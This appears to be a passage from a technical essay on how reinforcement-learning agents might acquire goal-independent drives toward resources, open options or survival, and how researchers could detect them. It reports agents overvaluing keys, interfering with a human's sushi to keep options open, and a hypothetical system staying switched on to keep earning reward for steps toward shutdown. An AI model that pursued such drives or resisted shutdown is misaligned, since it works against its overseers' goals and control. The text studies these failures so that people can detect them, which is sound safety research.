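An actor has no average value to inspect, but it may have an action preference that persists across goals. Some multi-task methods represent this preference separately. *Distral* (2017) trains a policy for each task and a shared policy meant to capture what the tasks have in common, and it penalises each task policy for departing from the shared one.

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, hide the goal from the shared policy, which they call the default policy, so it learns the average behaviour over goals. For example, a simulated body has to walk wherever it is going, and an agent in a maze mostly moves forward. The agent maximises its return minus α times the divergence between its own action probabilities and those of the default policy. On some tasks this sped up learning considerably.

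*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the best policy for each task under such a penalty. With the weight α written out, it is

π(a|s,g) = π₀(a|s) × exp[(Q(s,a,g) − V(s,g))/α]

where π₀ is the default policy, and Q and V take the penalty into account. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

log π(a|s,g) = log π₀(a|s) + (Q(s,a,g) − V(s,g))/α

Only the second part depends on the goal, so the first is the closest thing a policy has to a goal-independent term.

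On the small map, the perfect agent at S goes to H three times in four on average. Suppose this average behaviour is used as a fixed default. The default then gives H an advantage over D of α × log 3, or about 1.1α, in the same units as value. When the goal is D, going to D is worth 0.9 more than going to H. With α = 0.2, the agent goes to H 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.1% if the default gave both moves equal probability. With α = 1, it goes to H 55% of the time, passing up a goal one step away even though its designers never rewarded it for being in H.

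Galashov and colleagues remark that the default policy in effect works like a shaping reward during learning. Unlike a potential-based shaping reward, it can change which policy is best, because the agent keeps what it gains by following the default.

Whether such a preference is a drive or a habit depends on what information the default policy receives. In some experiments with simulated bodies, the default policy receives information about the body but not about its surroundings. A similarly limited default policy on the small map could learn only the habit of turning left at S. A default policy that received the map might learn to head for whichever state has more exits, and that preference would follow the hub if we moved it, as a drive would.

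Most agents have no separate default policy, but a researcher can compute one by averaging the actor's probabilities over goals. This average has the same problem as average values. A perfect agent also goes to H three times in four, so a strong shared preference is not evidence of a fault. To detect a fault, a researcher would check whether some of that preference remains when the goal is D.

### An agent rewarded for keeping its options open

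Researchers have also put a goal-independent term into an agent's reward on purpose. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, wanted agents to stop breaking things that their designers had forgotten to mention. Their idea was that breaking a vase matters because somebody may later want the agent to do something with the vase. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks:

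extra reward(s) = β × (1 − γ) × average over future tasks i of Vᵢ(s)

Here Vᵢ(s) is the optimal value of state s for reaching goal i, and β sets the importance of future tasks. The factor 1 − γ drops out in states where the current task ends. Apart from these scaling factors, the extra reward is the goal-independent term of a perfect agent. This agent receives it whatever its current task is, so by the definition used here the agent has a drive towards open options.

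In one grid world the shortest route went through a vase, and in another it pushed a box into a corner from which the agent couldn't retrieve it. An ordinary agent caused one side effect per episode in each. With the extra reward, computed exactly, the agent caused none, because it walked around the vase and pushed the box in a direction that left it movable. A simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state, which is the same formula with only one future task, failed with the box. Any push made the starting state unreachable, so this reward gave the agent no reason to avoid the corner.

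The drive also had an unwanted effect. In a world modelled on a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a human, who eats it, which removes every future task that involves the dish. Once in every episode, the agent with the extra reward took a longer route to its goal so that it could move the dish off the belt. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the reward as based on the agent's own ability to complete future tasks, so it doesn't account for whether the human gets to eat.

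Krakovna and colleagues derive when this happens in a minimal world with two states. The agent starts in the first, and if it does nothing special it moves to the second and can't come back. Apart from any current task, it has an incentive to interfere and stay where it is if

F(first) > (1 − γ) × F(second)

where F is the probability that a state is the goal of the future task. With a discount of 0.99, the incentive disappears only if the second state is at least 100 times as likely to be the goal as the first.

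Their remedy was to compare the agent with an imaginary one that had done nothing since the start. For each future task, the agent gets credit for being as close to the goal as the imaginary agent, but no extra credit for being closer. This rewards the agent for keeping options that would have existed anyway, but not for gaining new ones. With exact values, the agent stopped interfering with the sushi and still avoided the side effects. When a neural network estimated the values instead, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode, although some side effects remained.

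These agents all had a drive, but their success rates would have shown hardly any of it. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β they tried that still let an agent with exact values earn the full reward for its current task, so the drive showed only in the route the agent took.

The drive would hardly have shown in the size of the goal-independent term either. Adding the extra reward to the small map with β = 1 raises H's lead over D in the goal average by a tenth, from 0.425 to 0.4675. For the agent to give up goal D for a single step in H, β would have to exceed about 23.5. If the agent could wait in H and collect the extra reward at every step, a β of about 2.4 would be enough. Whether a drive of a given strength overrides the agent's goal therefore depends on the world the agent is in.

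### How much likelier is the term with a drive?

A finding supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In terms of odds,

odds of a drive after the finding = odds before × P(finding if there is a drive) / P(finding if there is none)

Nobody has measured these probabilities for trained agents, so the numbers here only illustrate the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has a drive towards resources. A large goal-independent term that rises with resources might appear in 95% of agents with such a drive, and also in 90% of capable agents without one, because resources are useful for most goals. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so finding the term raises the chance of a drive from 10% to 10.5%.

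The same finding is much better evidence that the agent has learned how its world works. An agent that has learned what fuel makes possible will value states with more fuel for nearly every goal that requires some travel, while an agent that has learned nothing has little reason to value them.

Suppose instead that the researcher finds an excess that correlates with resources, even for goals where resources are useless, and that this excess affects the actor's choices. If 80% of agents with a drive show this and 10% of agents without one do, perhaps because of errors that happen to correlate with resources, the likelihood ratio is 8. The probability of a drive then rises from 10% to 47%.

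The absence of a goal-independent term can be stronger evidence than its presence. If 5% of agents with a drive and 10% of agents without one lack the term, not finding it halves the odds that an agent has a drive. This holds only if the training reward contained no shaping, because shaping could have removed the term without changing the agent's behaviour.

The size of the term is informative when correct calculation would make it small. In the maze where every cell is within seven steps of the centre, POWER can be at most 0.07 lower at the corners than at the centre when the discount is 0.99, according to the bound from Turner and colleagues. If a trained agent's estimates put the corners 0.3 below the centre on the same scale, good planning can explain at most 0.07 of that gap, so some error or preference must account for at least 0.23.

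## How could training turn a common means into a drive?

Mill's miser first wanted money for what it would buy, then came to want it for its own sake. An agent could come to want fuel in the same way if it learned that fuel is generally useful but learned the exceptions less thoroughly. This could also happen if it never encountered an exception, or if training had rewarded it for getting fuel all along.

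### Exceptions that take longer to learn

Suppose a network estimates V(s,g) by adding two stored numbers, one for the state s, which it uses for every goal, and one for the combination of s and g. All the stored numbers start at zero, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average squared error over N equally common goals.

Training on any goal changes the number that the goals share, but only training on goal D changes the number for H under goal D. After training for a time t, the fraction of the error that remains is

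e^(−(1 + 1/N)t) for a state's average over goals

e^(−t/N) for the differences between goals

The network therefore learns the average N + 1 times as fast as the differences. With 100 goals, it has learned less than 5% of the differences by the time it has learned 99% of the average.

Call k the share of the goal-specific term that the network has learned, and suppose it already has the averages right. When the goal is D, the network's estimate of H minus its estimate of D is

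0.425 − 1.425k

When k = 1, this equals the correct value, −1. When k is below 0.425/1.425, or about 0.30, so little cancels that the agent goes to the hub. In general, if the averages favour H by L and the correct values favour D by m, the agent wrongly chooses H when k < L/(L + m). As k falls from 1, close decisions therefore go wrong first. If D were better by only 0.1, with the same averages, the agent would need a k of at least 0.81 to choose it.

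Most networks have no separate number for what the goals share, but a similar order of learning can appear without one. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses deep linear networks, which have several layers but only multiply and add. The analysis breaks the task into modes, much like the factors of a low-rank factorisation, and each mode has a strength s. For a network with one hidden layer, the amount a that it has learned of a mode grows at a rate of

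2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. Stronger modes reach the fast phase earlier, so the network learns in stages. Without a hidden layer, the rate is s − a, and all modes progress together.

For a network that takes a state on the small map and outputs its value for each of the four goals, the modes have strengths 2.41, 1.19, 1 and 1. The strongest mode is the factor that resembled the goal average. By itself, it gives H a value of 0.45 and D a value of 0.09 when the goal is D. Adding the second mode corrects these to 0 and 1.

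Suppose every mode starts at 0.001. At time 2, in units set by the learning rate, the network has learned 86% of the first mode and 9% of the second. When D is the goal, the network assigns a value of 0.35 to the hub, H, and 0.16 to D, so the agent goes to H. By time 2.6, the network has learned enough of the second mode for the agent to go to D. A network without a hidden layer, starting from zero, would assign D the higher value from the first update.

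The main weakness of this explanation is that the mistake goes away with more training. As long as goal D keeps coming up, its errors keep pushing the network towards the right values. The preference for the hub lasts only if training stops early, if D comes up so rarely that the network has hardly begun to learn it, or if the network is too small. A network with room for only one factor would send the agent to the hub for every goal, however long it trained.

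More capacity should therefore help, and so should more data, provided the data include the exceptions. More practice at reaching A, B and C teaches the agent nothing about when the hub is useless. Adding goals like D helps in two ways, because the network sees more examples of the exception and because H's average falls. If D is the goal one time in ten, the agent needs a k above 0.42 to go there, but if D is the goal four times in ten, it needs only 0.12. (Past about 47%, the average favours D, and an undertrained agent would make the opposite mistake.)

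The calculation with N goals is also pessimistic, because it assumes the network learns every exception separately. If 25 different goals all make the hub useless and the network represents them similarly, it can learn a single exception from the examples of all 25.

The evidence so far is theoretical and comes from networks much simpler than those in most agents. These simpler networks learn from fixed targets, whereas an agent's value network usually learns partly from its own changing estimates. Researchers could test the theory in agents by checking whether the pull towards resources is strongest fairly early in training and then fades, fastest for the goals that come up most often.

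### When the means always comes with the end

Training can't correct an agent for ignoring an exception that never comes up. If the agent on the map trained only on goals A, B and C, going to H would always be right. An agent that valued H for its own sake would get the same reward as one that valued it only as a means, so training would not favor either.

The keys-and-chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues came close to this. Their agent trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. Opening a chest used up a key, and chests outnumbered keys two to one, so nearly every key was worth having. In the test mazes, the agent kept collecting surplus keys and earned much less reward than in training. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have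 learned to collect keys because keys provided more frequent feedback than chests and were correlated with reward in training.

The experiment shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops serving the end. It can't show that an agent would carry a liking for keys from one goal to another, because it used a single reward, for opening chests, rather than many goals.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the task and measured how many exceptions training needs to stop the agent from overvaluing keys. Most of their training mazes had three keys and ten chests. The rest, like the test mazes, had ten keys and three chests. The agent could open at most three chests in a test maze, so carrying more than three keys was a sign that it overvalued them. With standard training, the agent kept overvaluing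 keys until about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests.

Other mistakes took fewer exceptions to prevent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that in the platform game where the coin was otherwise always at the right-hand end, placing it at random in 2% of the training levels was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was also enough, and that the agent then found coins anywhere. One possible reason keys are harder is that collecting surplus keys lowers the agent's return so little. With the discount of 0.999 that both groups used, a 20-step detour reduces the value of the next chest by only 2%, unless the episode runs out of time.

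Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training can allow this kind of mistake when it rarely does harm. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and that pursuing the means for its own sake does harm only in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues it everywhere then loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible return, it may stop at this one whenever α ≤ ε. The theorem shows only that training could produce such an agent, not which of the nearly optimal policies a network would learn.

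Their remedy is to keep choosing levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between its return and the best possible one. An agent that wastes time on surplus keys does badly in mazes full of keys, so it gets more of those mazes. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, their most flexible version of this method prevented the mistake at every non-zero share of exceptions they tried. But when they estimated it from the best return the agent had achieved so far on each level, that version did worse on keys and chests than standard training. High returns are hard to achieve in a maze with only three chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

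Even when the mistake occurs, the result may be a habit rather than a drive. In the platform game, for example, the actor's behaviour didn't match the critic's values. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall at the end of the level, but when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got that far. The key-collecting agent might likewise have learned to move towards keys without assigning them any lasting value.

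Language-model agents, which can bring associations from their earlier training to a new task, provide some related evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a test in a grid world that contained a key with no use. The agent left the key alone in most runs but picked it up in 17% of them. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. The paper conjectures that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which is close to Mill's explanation of the love of money.

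Training on many goals could make this kind of mistake less likely, because keys will be useless for some goals without anyone planning it. But that depends on the goals. If every task the designers thought of required travel, fuel would be useful in all of them, and adding another hundred such tasks wouldn't separate the means from the end.

### Rewards that already pay for the means

Designers often reward progress towards a goal because an agent rewarded only at the end learns slowly. In a task from *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a target. It gets 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the target. If the door were already open, the key would be useless, but the agent would still get 0.2 for picking it up. Counting only the rewards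 for the key and the target, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would gain by going 18 steps out of its way to fetch the key.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward contains some of the value that a state has only as a means. Leaving aside changes of scale and added constants, which don't affect the best policy, their definition is

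proxy reward(s) = (1 − β) × r(s) + β × V(s)

Here r is the reward that people want the agent to maximise, V is the value of a state under the best policy for r, and β is between 0 and 1. The proxy is the true reward when β = 0, but when β = 1 the agent is rewarded for being in states with high V, whether or not it goes on to obtain any of the true reward.

Their example has three states:

| State | True reward | What the agent can do there |
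|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to leave, which works with a small probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | Return to the common state |

The agent aims to maximize its average reward per step, with no discount. The best policy is to keep moving, losing 1 at the instrumental goal each time to collect M. The worst is to stay at the instrumental goal and lose 1 at every step.

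With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy averages a true reward of about 1.1 per step. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. The instrumental goal is worth almost as much because an agent there is one step away from collecting 20.

Let β be 0.15. Staying at the instrumental goal earns a proxy reward of −0.85 + 0.15 × 16.8, or about 1.7 per step. Going round the loop averages about 1.3, because the agent spends most of its time stuck in the common state. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step. This happens for any β above about 0.13. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, it happens with a β of just over 0.002.

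The theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of mixing, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy gets the worst possible true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Such mixing can enter a reward unintentionally. Many systems learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Suppose someone who wants the agent to reach A compares a clip of it moving from S to H with one of it moving from S to D. Neither clip shows the agent reaching A, but the person chooses the first because H leads there. A common learning method assumes that people judge only the rewards within the clips, so it assigns reward to being in H itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose by looking ahead in this way and each clip covers a single step, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, given unlimited data and enough overlap among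 the comparisons. This corresponds to a β of 1, while longer clips produce a less complete mixture.

They point to an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that was trained on a learned reward and had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine a system that people want to shut down. If it is rewarded for steps towards shutdown, it could keep getting reward by staying switched on and repeating those steps.

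#### When mixing does little harm

The three-state example requires that the agent can't visit the high-reward state very often, and that it can easily stay in or return to a state that has high value but a reward well below average. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for this example and expect their exact formula to be too strict for most learned rewards.

The same mixing does no harm on the small map, because the agent can stay at its goal indefinitely. Even if it could also wait in H, mixing in the value for the *current* goal wouldn't give it a drive towards the hub. When the goal is A, the proxy gives 0.9β per step in H and 0.1 + 0.9β in A, so the agent always moves on. When the goal is D, H has no value, so the proxy gives nothing there.

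Training could turn a common means into a drive if it mixed the average value over goals into the reward. This might happen if one reward model were trained on people's choices across many tasks without being told which task each choice came from. H would then give a reward of 0.675β per step for every goal. With β = 0.2, that is 0.135, while the goal state gives 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13, so the agent would wait in H forever, even when the goal was D. Krakovna and colleagues deliberately added such a term to the reward to make their agents keep options open, but here it would be unintended.

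A drive of this kind would also be harder to detect. An agent that had learned the mixed reward perfectly would have exactly the values that reward justified, so a researcher who calculated the correct values from the reward would find no excess. To detect the drive, the researcher would have to compare the agent's values with what the designers intended.

### Why a limited agent may need rewards for means

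Rewarding an agent for means as well as ends can work better when the agent can't work out for itself how useful the means are. Marklund and colleagues recount that Singh, Lewis and Barto studied reward functions produced by simulated evolution and found that these often reward means as well as ends because this speeds up learning. Biologists often give a similar explanation for why animals want food and play, which matter to evolution only through their effect on reproduction.

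The small map shows how this can work for an agent with poor foresight, one that looks only one step ahead and takes the move with the highest immediate reward. When the goal is A, B or C, the agent sees no reward in either direction from S, so it picks at random and ends up in the dead end half the time. Its average return over the four goals is 0.53. If we add a reward of 0.05 for each step in H, the agent goes to H when the goal is A, B or C, and from there it can see the goal. When the goal is D, it still goes to D, because 0.1 is more than 0.05. Its average return on the *original* reward rises to 0.83, the same as a perfect agent's.

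The extra reward made up for the agent's poor foresight, but it does harm if the agent later learns to plan ahead and still receives it. If the agent can wait in H, collecting 0.05 at every step is worth 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, whatever the goal. That is as much as the private bonus was worth, so this agent too would give up goal D if D were eight steps away.

A designer could have avoided this by giving H a potential of 0.05 instead of a reward. The bonus for moving to H would still guide the short-sighted agent, but would no longer lead it away from D once the agent could plan ahead.

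## How can the term be found inside a trained agent?

An agent with a drive can have the same success rate as an agent without one. A tester therefore has to compare the agent's learned values with the correct ones, and then check whether the difference affects the agent's choices.

### Comparing learned and correct values

The test needs a world small enough that the tester can calculate the correct values. A maze with 100 cells and ten fuel levels has 1,000 states. If any cell can be the goal, there are 100,000 pairs of state and goal, which a laptop can handle. Fuel must be useless for some of those pairs, for instance because the goal is within walking distance. The tester trains an agent on many goals, with the goal as an input, and repeats the training with several random seeds in case one run is unusual.

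The critic then gives a value for every pair, including those with states the agent never visits on its own. The values for those states are extrapolated from other states, so an excess that appears only in unvisited states may just reflect missing data.

"Correct" could mean the return of the best policy or the return that this agent's own policy earns. When the goal is D, eight steps from S, the agent with the private bonus expects 0.45 but goes to H and earns nothing, while the best policy would earn 0.43. The agent's estimate at S is therefore only 0.02 above the best policy's return, but 0.45 above its own. Comparing the estimate with the agent's own return is more useful, because that is what a critic normally estimates. In a small world, the formula V = MR gives that return exactly.

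After splitting both tables, the tester has a learned state term and a correct one. A regression finds the numbers a and b₁ to b₅ that best fit each of them:

state term ≈ a + b₁ × fuel + b₂ × open options + b₃ × time left + b₄ × distance + b₅ × progress

Distance is the average distance to the goals, and progress is how much of its task the agent has completed. If the tester left time, distance and progress out of the regression, their effects could be mistaken for an effect of fuel. For example, an agent that starts with a full tank and burns a unit at every step has the most fuel when it has the most time left, and time helps with every goal. If fuel and time always fall together, no regression can separate their effects. The tester then has to create states that break the pattern, such as a full tank near the end of an episode.

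Controlling for open options is trickier. Fuel is useful mainly because it keeps distant places within reach, so if the regression includes open options, b₁ measures only what fuel adds beyond that. Running the regression both with and without them is probably best.

The small map is only big enough to measure one of these quantities, the number of terminal states that the agent can still reach. This is four from S, three from H and one from each of the others. The perfect agent's average value rises by 0.20 for each additional terminal state, and the average of the agent with the bonus rises by 0.35. Since even the perfect agent has a positive slope, the sign of a drive is the difference of 0.15 between the two slopes. The tester would get the same 0.15 by subtracting the correct averages first and regressing the excess, because a least-squares slope is linear in the values being fitted.

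The tester should then look at the excess for each goal separately. For the agent with the bonus, it is still 0.5 at H when the goal is D, which H can't help with. But even an excess like this could be a harmless potential, or could be in a critic that hardly affects the actor, so the rest of the test is about the actor.

### Probing for the excess

A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. A linear probe predicts the excess as a weighted sum of the activations h:

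excess ≈ w·h + b

The tester fits w and b on some states and checks the predictions on others. Accurate predictions from the actor's activations would show that those activations contain information about the excess.

A probe's success in predicting the excess from an agent's activations is weak evidence by itself. Suppose the excess is 0.1 for every unit of fuel. A probe could then predict it perfectly from the activations of any agent that represents its fuel level, even one with no preference for fuel. One check is to train a second probe to predict the same values from the activations of an agent that doesn't have the excess. If the second probe does just as well, the first one is only detecting the fuel level.

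A probe can also compute the answer itself from whatever the network has copied from its input. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The same kind of probe did far worse when trained on the raw picture of the board than when trained on the agent's activations, so the agent had evidently computed part of the answer.

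A network may not use the information that a probe finds. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) credits this point to Hewitt and Liang, who examined probes with control tasks. It also lists methods that test use more directly, by erasing or changing information in the activations. Such an edit should alter only the targeted information. The paper compares its edits with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. A test for drives needs the same comparisons, since an agent might stop fetching fuel only because the edit has broken its ability to navigate.

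### Removing and amplifying what the probe finds

To remove the component that the probe has found, the tester replaces the activations h with

h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] × w

Adding the same quantity instead of subtracting it doubles the component.

Suppose again that the agent at S on the small map picks each move with probability proportional to exp(Q/0.2). We can compare an edit that removes the bonus with one that keeps the bonus but removes H's value for the current goal.

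| Chance of going to H from S | Goal A | Goal D |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.8% | 9.5% |
| Bonus removed | 98.3% | 1.1% |
| H's value for the current goal removed | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Removing the bonus divides the odds of going to H by about 9.5 for both goals, although the change in percentages is much easier to see for D. Removing the goal-related value divides the odds by about 57 when the goal is A and doesn't change them when the goal is D. Editing a drive should therefore change the odds by a similar factor under every goal, while the effect of editing instrumental value should depend on the goal.

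Doubling works in the same way, because H has no goal-related value to double when the goal is D. Adding a fixed amount along w does not distinguish the two cases, because it would push the agent towards H for every goal, whatever the component originally represented.

An agent that always takes its highest-valued move gives the tester less evidence, because it makes the same choices at S on the original map with or without the bonus. The tester needs decisions that are nearly tied. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* created a tie by offering its agent two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas an indifferent agent would have done so in about half.

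Another kind of edit, called an interchange intervention, copies activations from one run into another. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses these edits to separate what determines which object a robot selects from what determines where its arm reaches. The researchers write down in advance what each kind of copy should do. If they change which object the robot selects, the arm should reach for the new object where it sits in the original scene. If they change the visual location instead, the robot should still select the object it was originally asked for but reach to a different place.

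The same method could separate an agent's liking for fuel from its belief about how much it has. Suppose a tester copies activations from a run with a full tank into a run with an empty one. If the activations encode the fuel level, the agent should set off for goals it can't reach. If they encode only a liking for fuel, it should turn towards or away from fuel more often but still judge correctly how far it can go.

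### Planting a drive on purpose

If the test finds nothing, the agent may have no drive, or the test may be too weak to detect it. To tell these apart, the tester trains extra agents with a known bonus for holding fuel, in several sizes including zero, and runs the whole procedure on them. The tester must still compute the correct values from the original reward, without the bonus. A negative result is then evidence only against drives at least as strong as the smallest bonus the test can detect. Ideally, the person running the test wouldn't know which agents have the bonus.

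*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes a critic that has a separate output for each part of the reward, and these outputs add up to the total value. If the planted bonus had its own output, the tester could read off how much it contributed to every estimate and check the rest of the procedure against that.

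MacGlashan and colleagues also measure a component's influence, meaning how much the agent's preferred action would change without it. In one of their examples, a component contributes a lot of value but has little influence, because the agent gets nearly the same amount whatever it does. Influence also varies from moment to moment. In a simulated walking task with obstacles, the reward for moving forward mostly outweighed the penalty for falling, except at two points, the first when the walker was about to fall into a pit. A planted bonus might likewise matter in only a few states, so a tester who averaged over a whole episode could miss it.

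Their method splits value by parts of the reward the designers already know about, so it can't find a drive that nobody planted. A planted bonus may also be easier to find than a drive that arises by accident, because the bonus is in the reward throughout training, which pushes the critic to learn it. An accidental preference might exist only in the actor. Passing the planted-bonus control is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show that a method can find an accidental drive.

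No published study appears to have run this whole test. The closest studies each cover part of it, and two of them used agents with a single reward scheme and no goal input, so there was no V(s,g) to split.

### Possessions that lower the critic's estimate

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and has to eat, drink and sleep. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, and gains or loses 0.1 whenever its health rises or falls by a point.

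The researchers changed one part of the agent's observation at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate moved. In one experiment, they took an early and a late moment from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped only the agent's possessions between them. In 89.1% of the pairs, the late possessions lowered the estimate at both moments.

This result makes sense given the rewards, although it is the opposite of what one would expect from a critic that valued resources in general. An agent that owns a stone pickaxe has already collected the reward for making one. Because the agent has no memory, its possessions are a good clue to how many one-time rewards remain. The regression therefore has to control for progress. Otherwise, it might give resources a negative weight that has little to do with their usefulness.

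The critic assigned value to some possessions when the agent could use them. Only an iron pickaxe can mine a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments just before the agent collected its first diamond, and compared the critic's value estimates for all four combinations of having or not having the pickaxe and the diamond. The estimate was highest with both in 95.6% of cases. The presence of water usually raised the estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

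The researchers expected these rankings from the rules of the game but did not calculate the values. The rankings show that the critic often has the right order, but without calculated values to subtract, they don't show whether the differences are the right size. The critic also usually gave a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the critic using possessions to gauge progress. Without correct values, nobody can tell whether this is a mistake.

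The agent entered lava in 69.0% of episodes, which is relevant to claims about self-preservation, one of the usual examples of a convergently instrumental aim. Lava ended the episode without a penalty, whereas hunger or thirst would first have reduced the agent's health. Losing a point of health and regaining it ten steps later still lowers the return by 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.01, because later rewards are discounted. So once most of the one-time rewards were gone, staying alive could have a negative value.

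When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it no longer ended its episodes by entering lava, and it did better at the two hardest achievements. The first agent needed to survive to earn most of its rewards, but it did not acquire a drive to survive strong enough to keep it out of the lava. This is weak evidence about agents in general, since each version came from a single training run. The explanation may also be incomplete, because the critic's estimate was negative in only 72% of the states just before the agent entered lava.

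### Redirecting an agent through its weights

In 2025, researchers working with Craftax, a related game, tried to find and change an agent's subgoals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers trained linear probes to predict which achievement the agent would complete next, what it would gather or craft next, and which square it would interact with.

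The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation. An agent that has wood and is standing next to a crafting table will probably make something, and one can predict that without looking inside it. Without this comparison, the probes' accuracy might have been mistaken for evidence that they had found the agent's goals. The researchers also pushed the activations in the directions the probes had found, but this didn't change the agent's behavior.

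A second approach worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on narrower rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows or making torches, and discouraged large changes to the weights. They moved the weights that had changed most in each copy back into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much under the new reward as the copy did.

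The researchers compared the 0.5% of weights (25,000) that changed most for each reward, and found that these sets overlapped for several pairs of rewards. Two random sets of that size would share about 125 weights. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons shared far more, as expected, because both tasks need exploration, survival and fighting. When the researchers transplanted the sets for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

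It makes sense to look for a standing preference in the weights that matter for many rewards, but those weights could just as well hold shared skills. A possible next step is to transplant only the shared weights. If they hold skills, the agent that receives them should get better at many tasks. If they hold a preference for some resource, that agent should collect more of it even when the task gives it no reason to.

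### A value-like signal in robot policies

Some robot policies have no critic. They take camera images and a written instruction as input and learn to imitate recorded actions. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of value in several of these policies. They used 1,400 recorded attempts at tasks such as pushing a plate. Each moment of a successful attempt got the label 0.99ⁿ, where n is roughly the number of steps left, and each moment of a failed attempt got 0. They then trained a linear probe to predict the labels from each policy's activations.

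Such a probe could score well by detecting how easy the task is or how much time has passed, so Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of moments from the same task and timestep. For a policy called Pi0.5, their main probe gave the higher score to the moment with the higher label in 94.2% of 4,605 pairs, compared with 50% when they shuffled the labels within the pairs.

The signal may come more from the scene than from the policy, since much of what distinguishes a promising attempt from a failing one seems to be visible in the image. On tasks left out of the probe's training, the best features of Pi0.5 explained 55% of the variation in the labels. Two general-purpose image models reached 51%, and a random projection, which mixes its inputs with arbitrary weights, reached 39%.

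Zhang and colleagues also swapped the written instruction while leaving the image unchanged. With their main probe, the original instruction scored higher than the substitute in only 53.7% of pairs, and in two further versions the substitute scored slightly higher on average. The score therefore depends on the scene far more consistently than on whether the instruction fits it. This score is perhaps the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a goal-independent term, but nobody has averaged it over goals or checked whether it rises with resources. In a second benchmark, probes that did well on familiar tasks also did worse on unfamiliar ones than guessing the average would have.

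Finally, the researchers used the probe to help choose the robot's actions. Pi0.5 proposed 16 short action sequences, a simulator ran each one, and a selector picked the best. Success at pushing the plate rose to 44.3%, compared with 33.7% for a random choice among the same proposals and 26.7% for the policy acting normally. The gain was smaller on a task with a wine rack and almost zero on opening a drawer. The selector also received each sequence's reward and whether it had succeeded in the simulator, so the gain can't be credited to the probe alone. And because the selector was added from outside, the gain shows that the information is useful for choosing actions, not that Pi0.5 uses it.

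### Are there only reflexes?

The Craftax researchers concluded that their agent had reflexes tied to particular goals, and no long-range reasoning that could be directed at a new goal. This suggests an objection to the whole test. A trained actor may be a collection of situational responses, such as attacking a zombie that comes close, and contain nothing that resembles a value function. Splitting the critic's values would then reveal nothing about how the agent acts.

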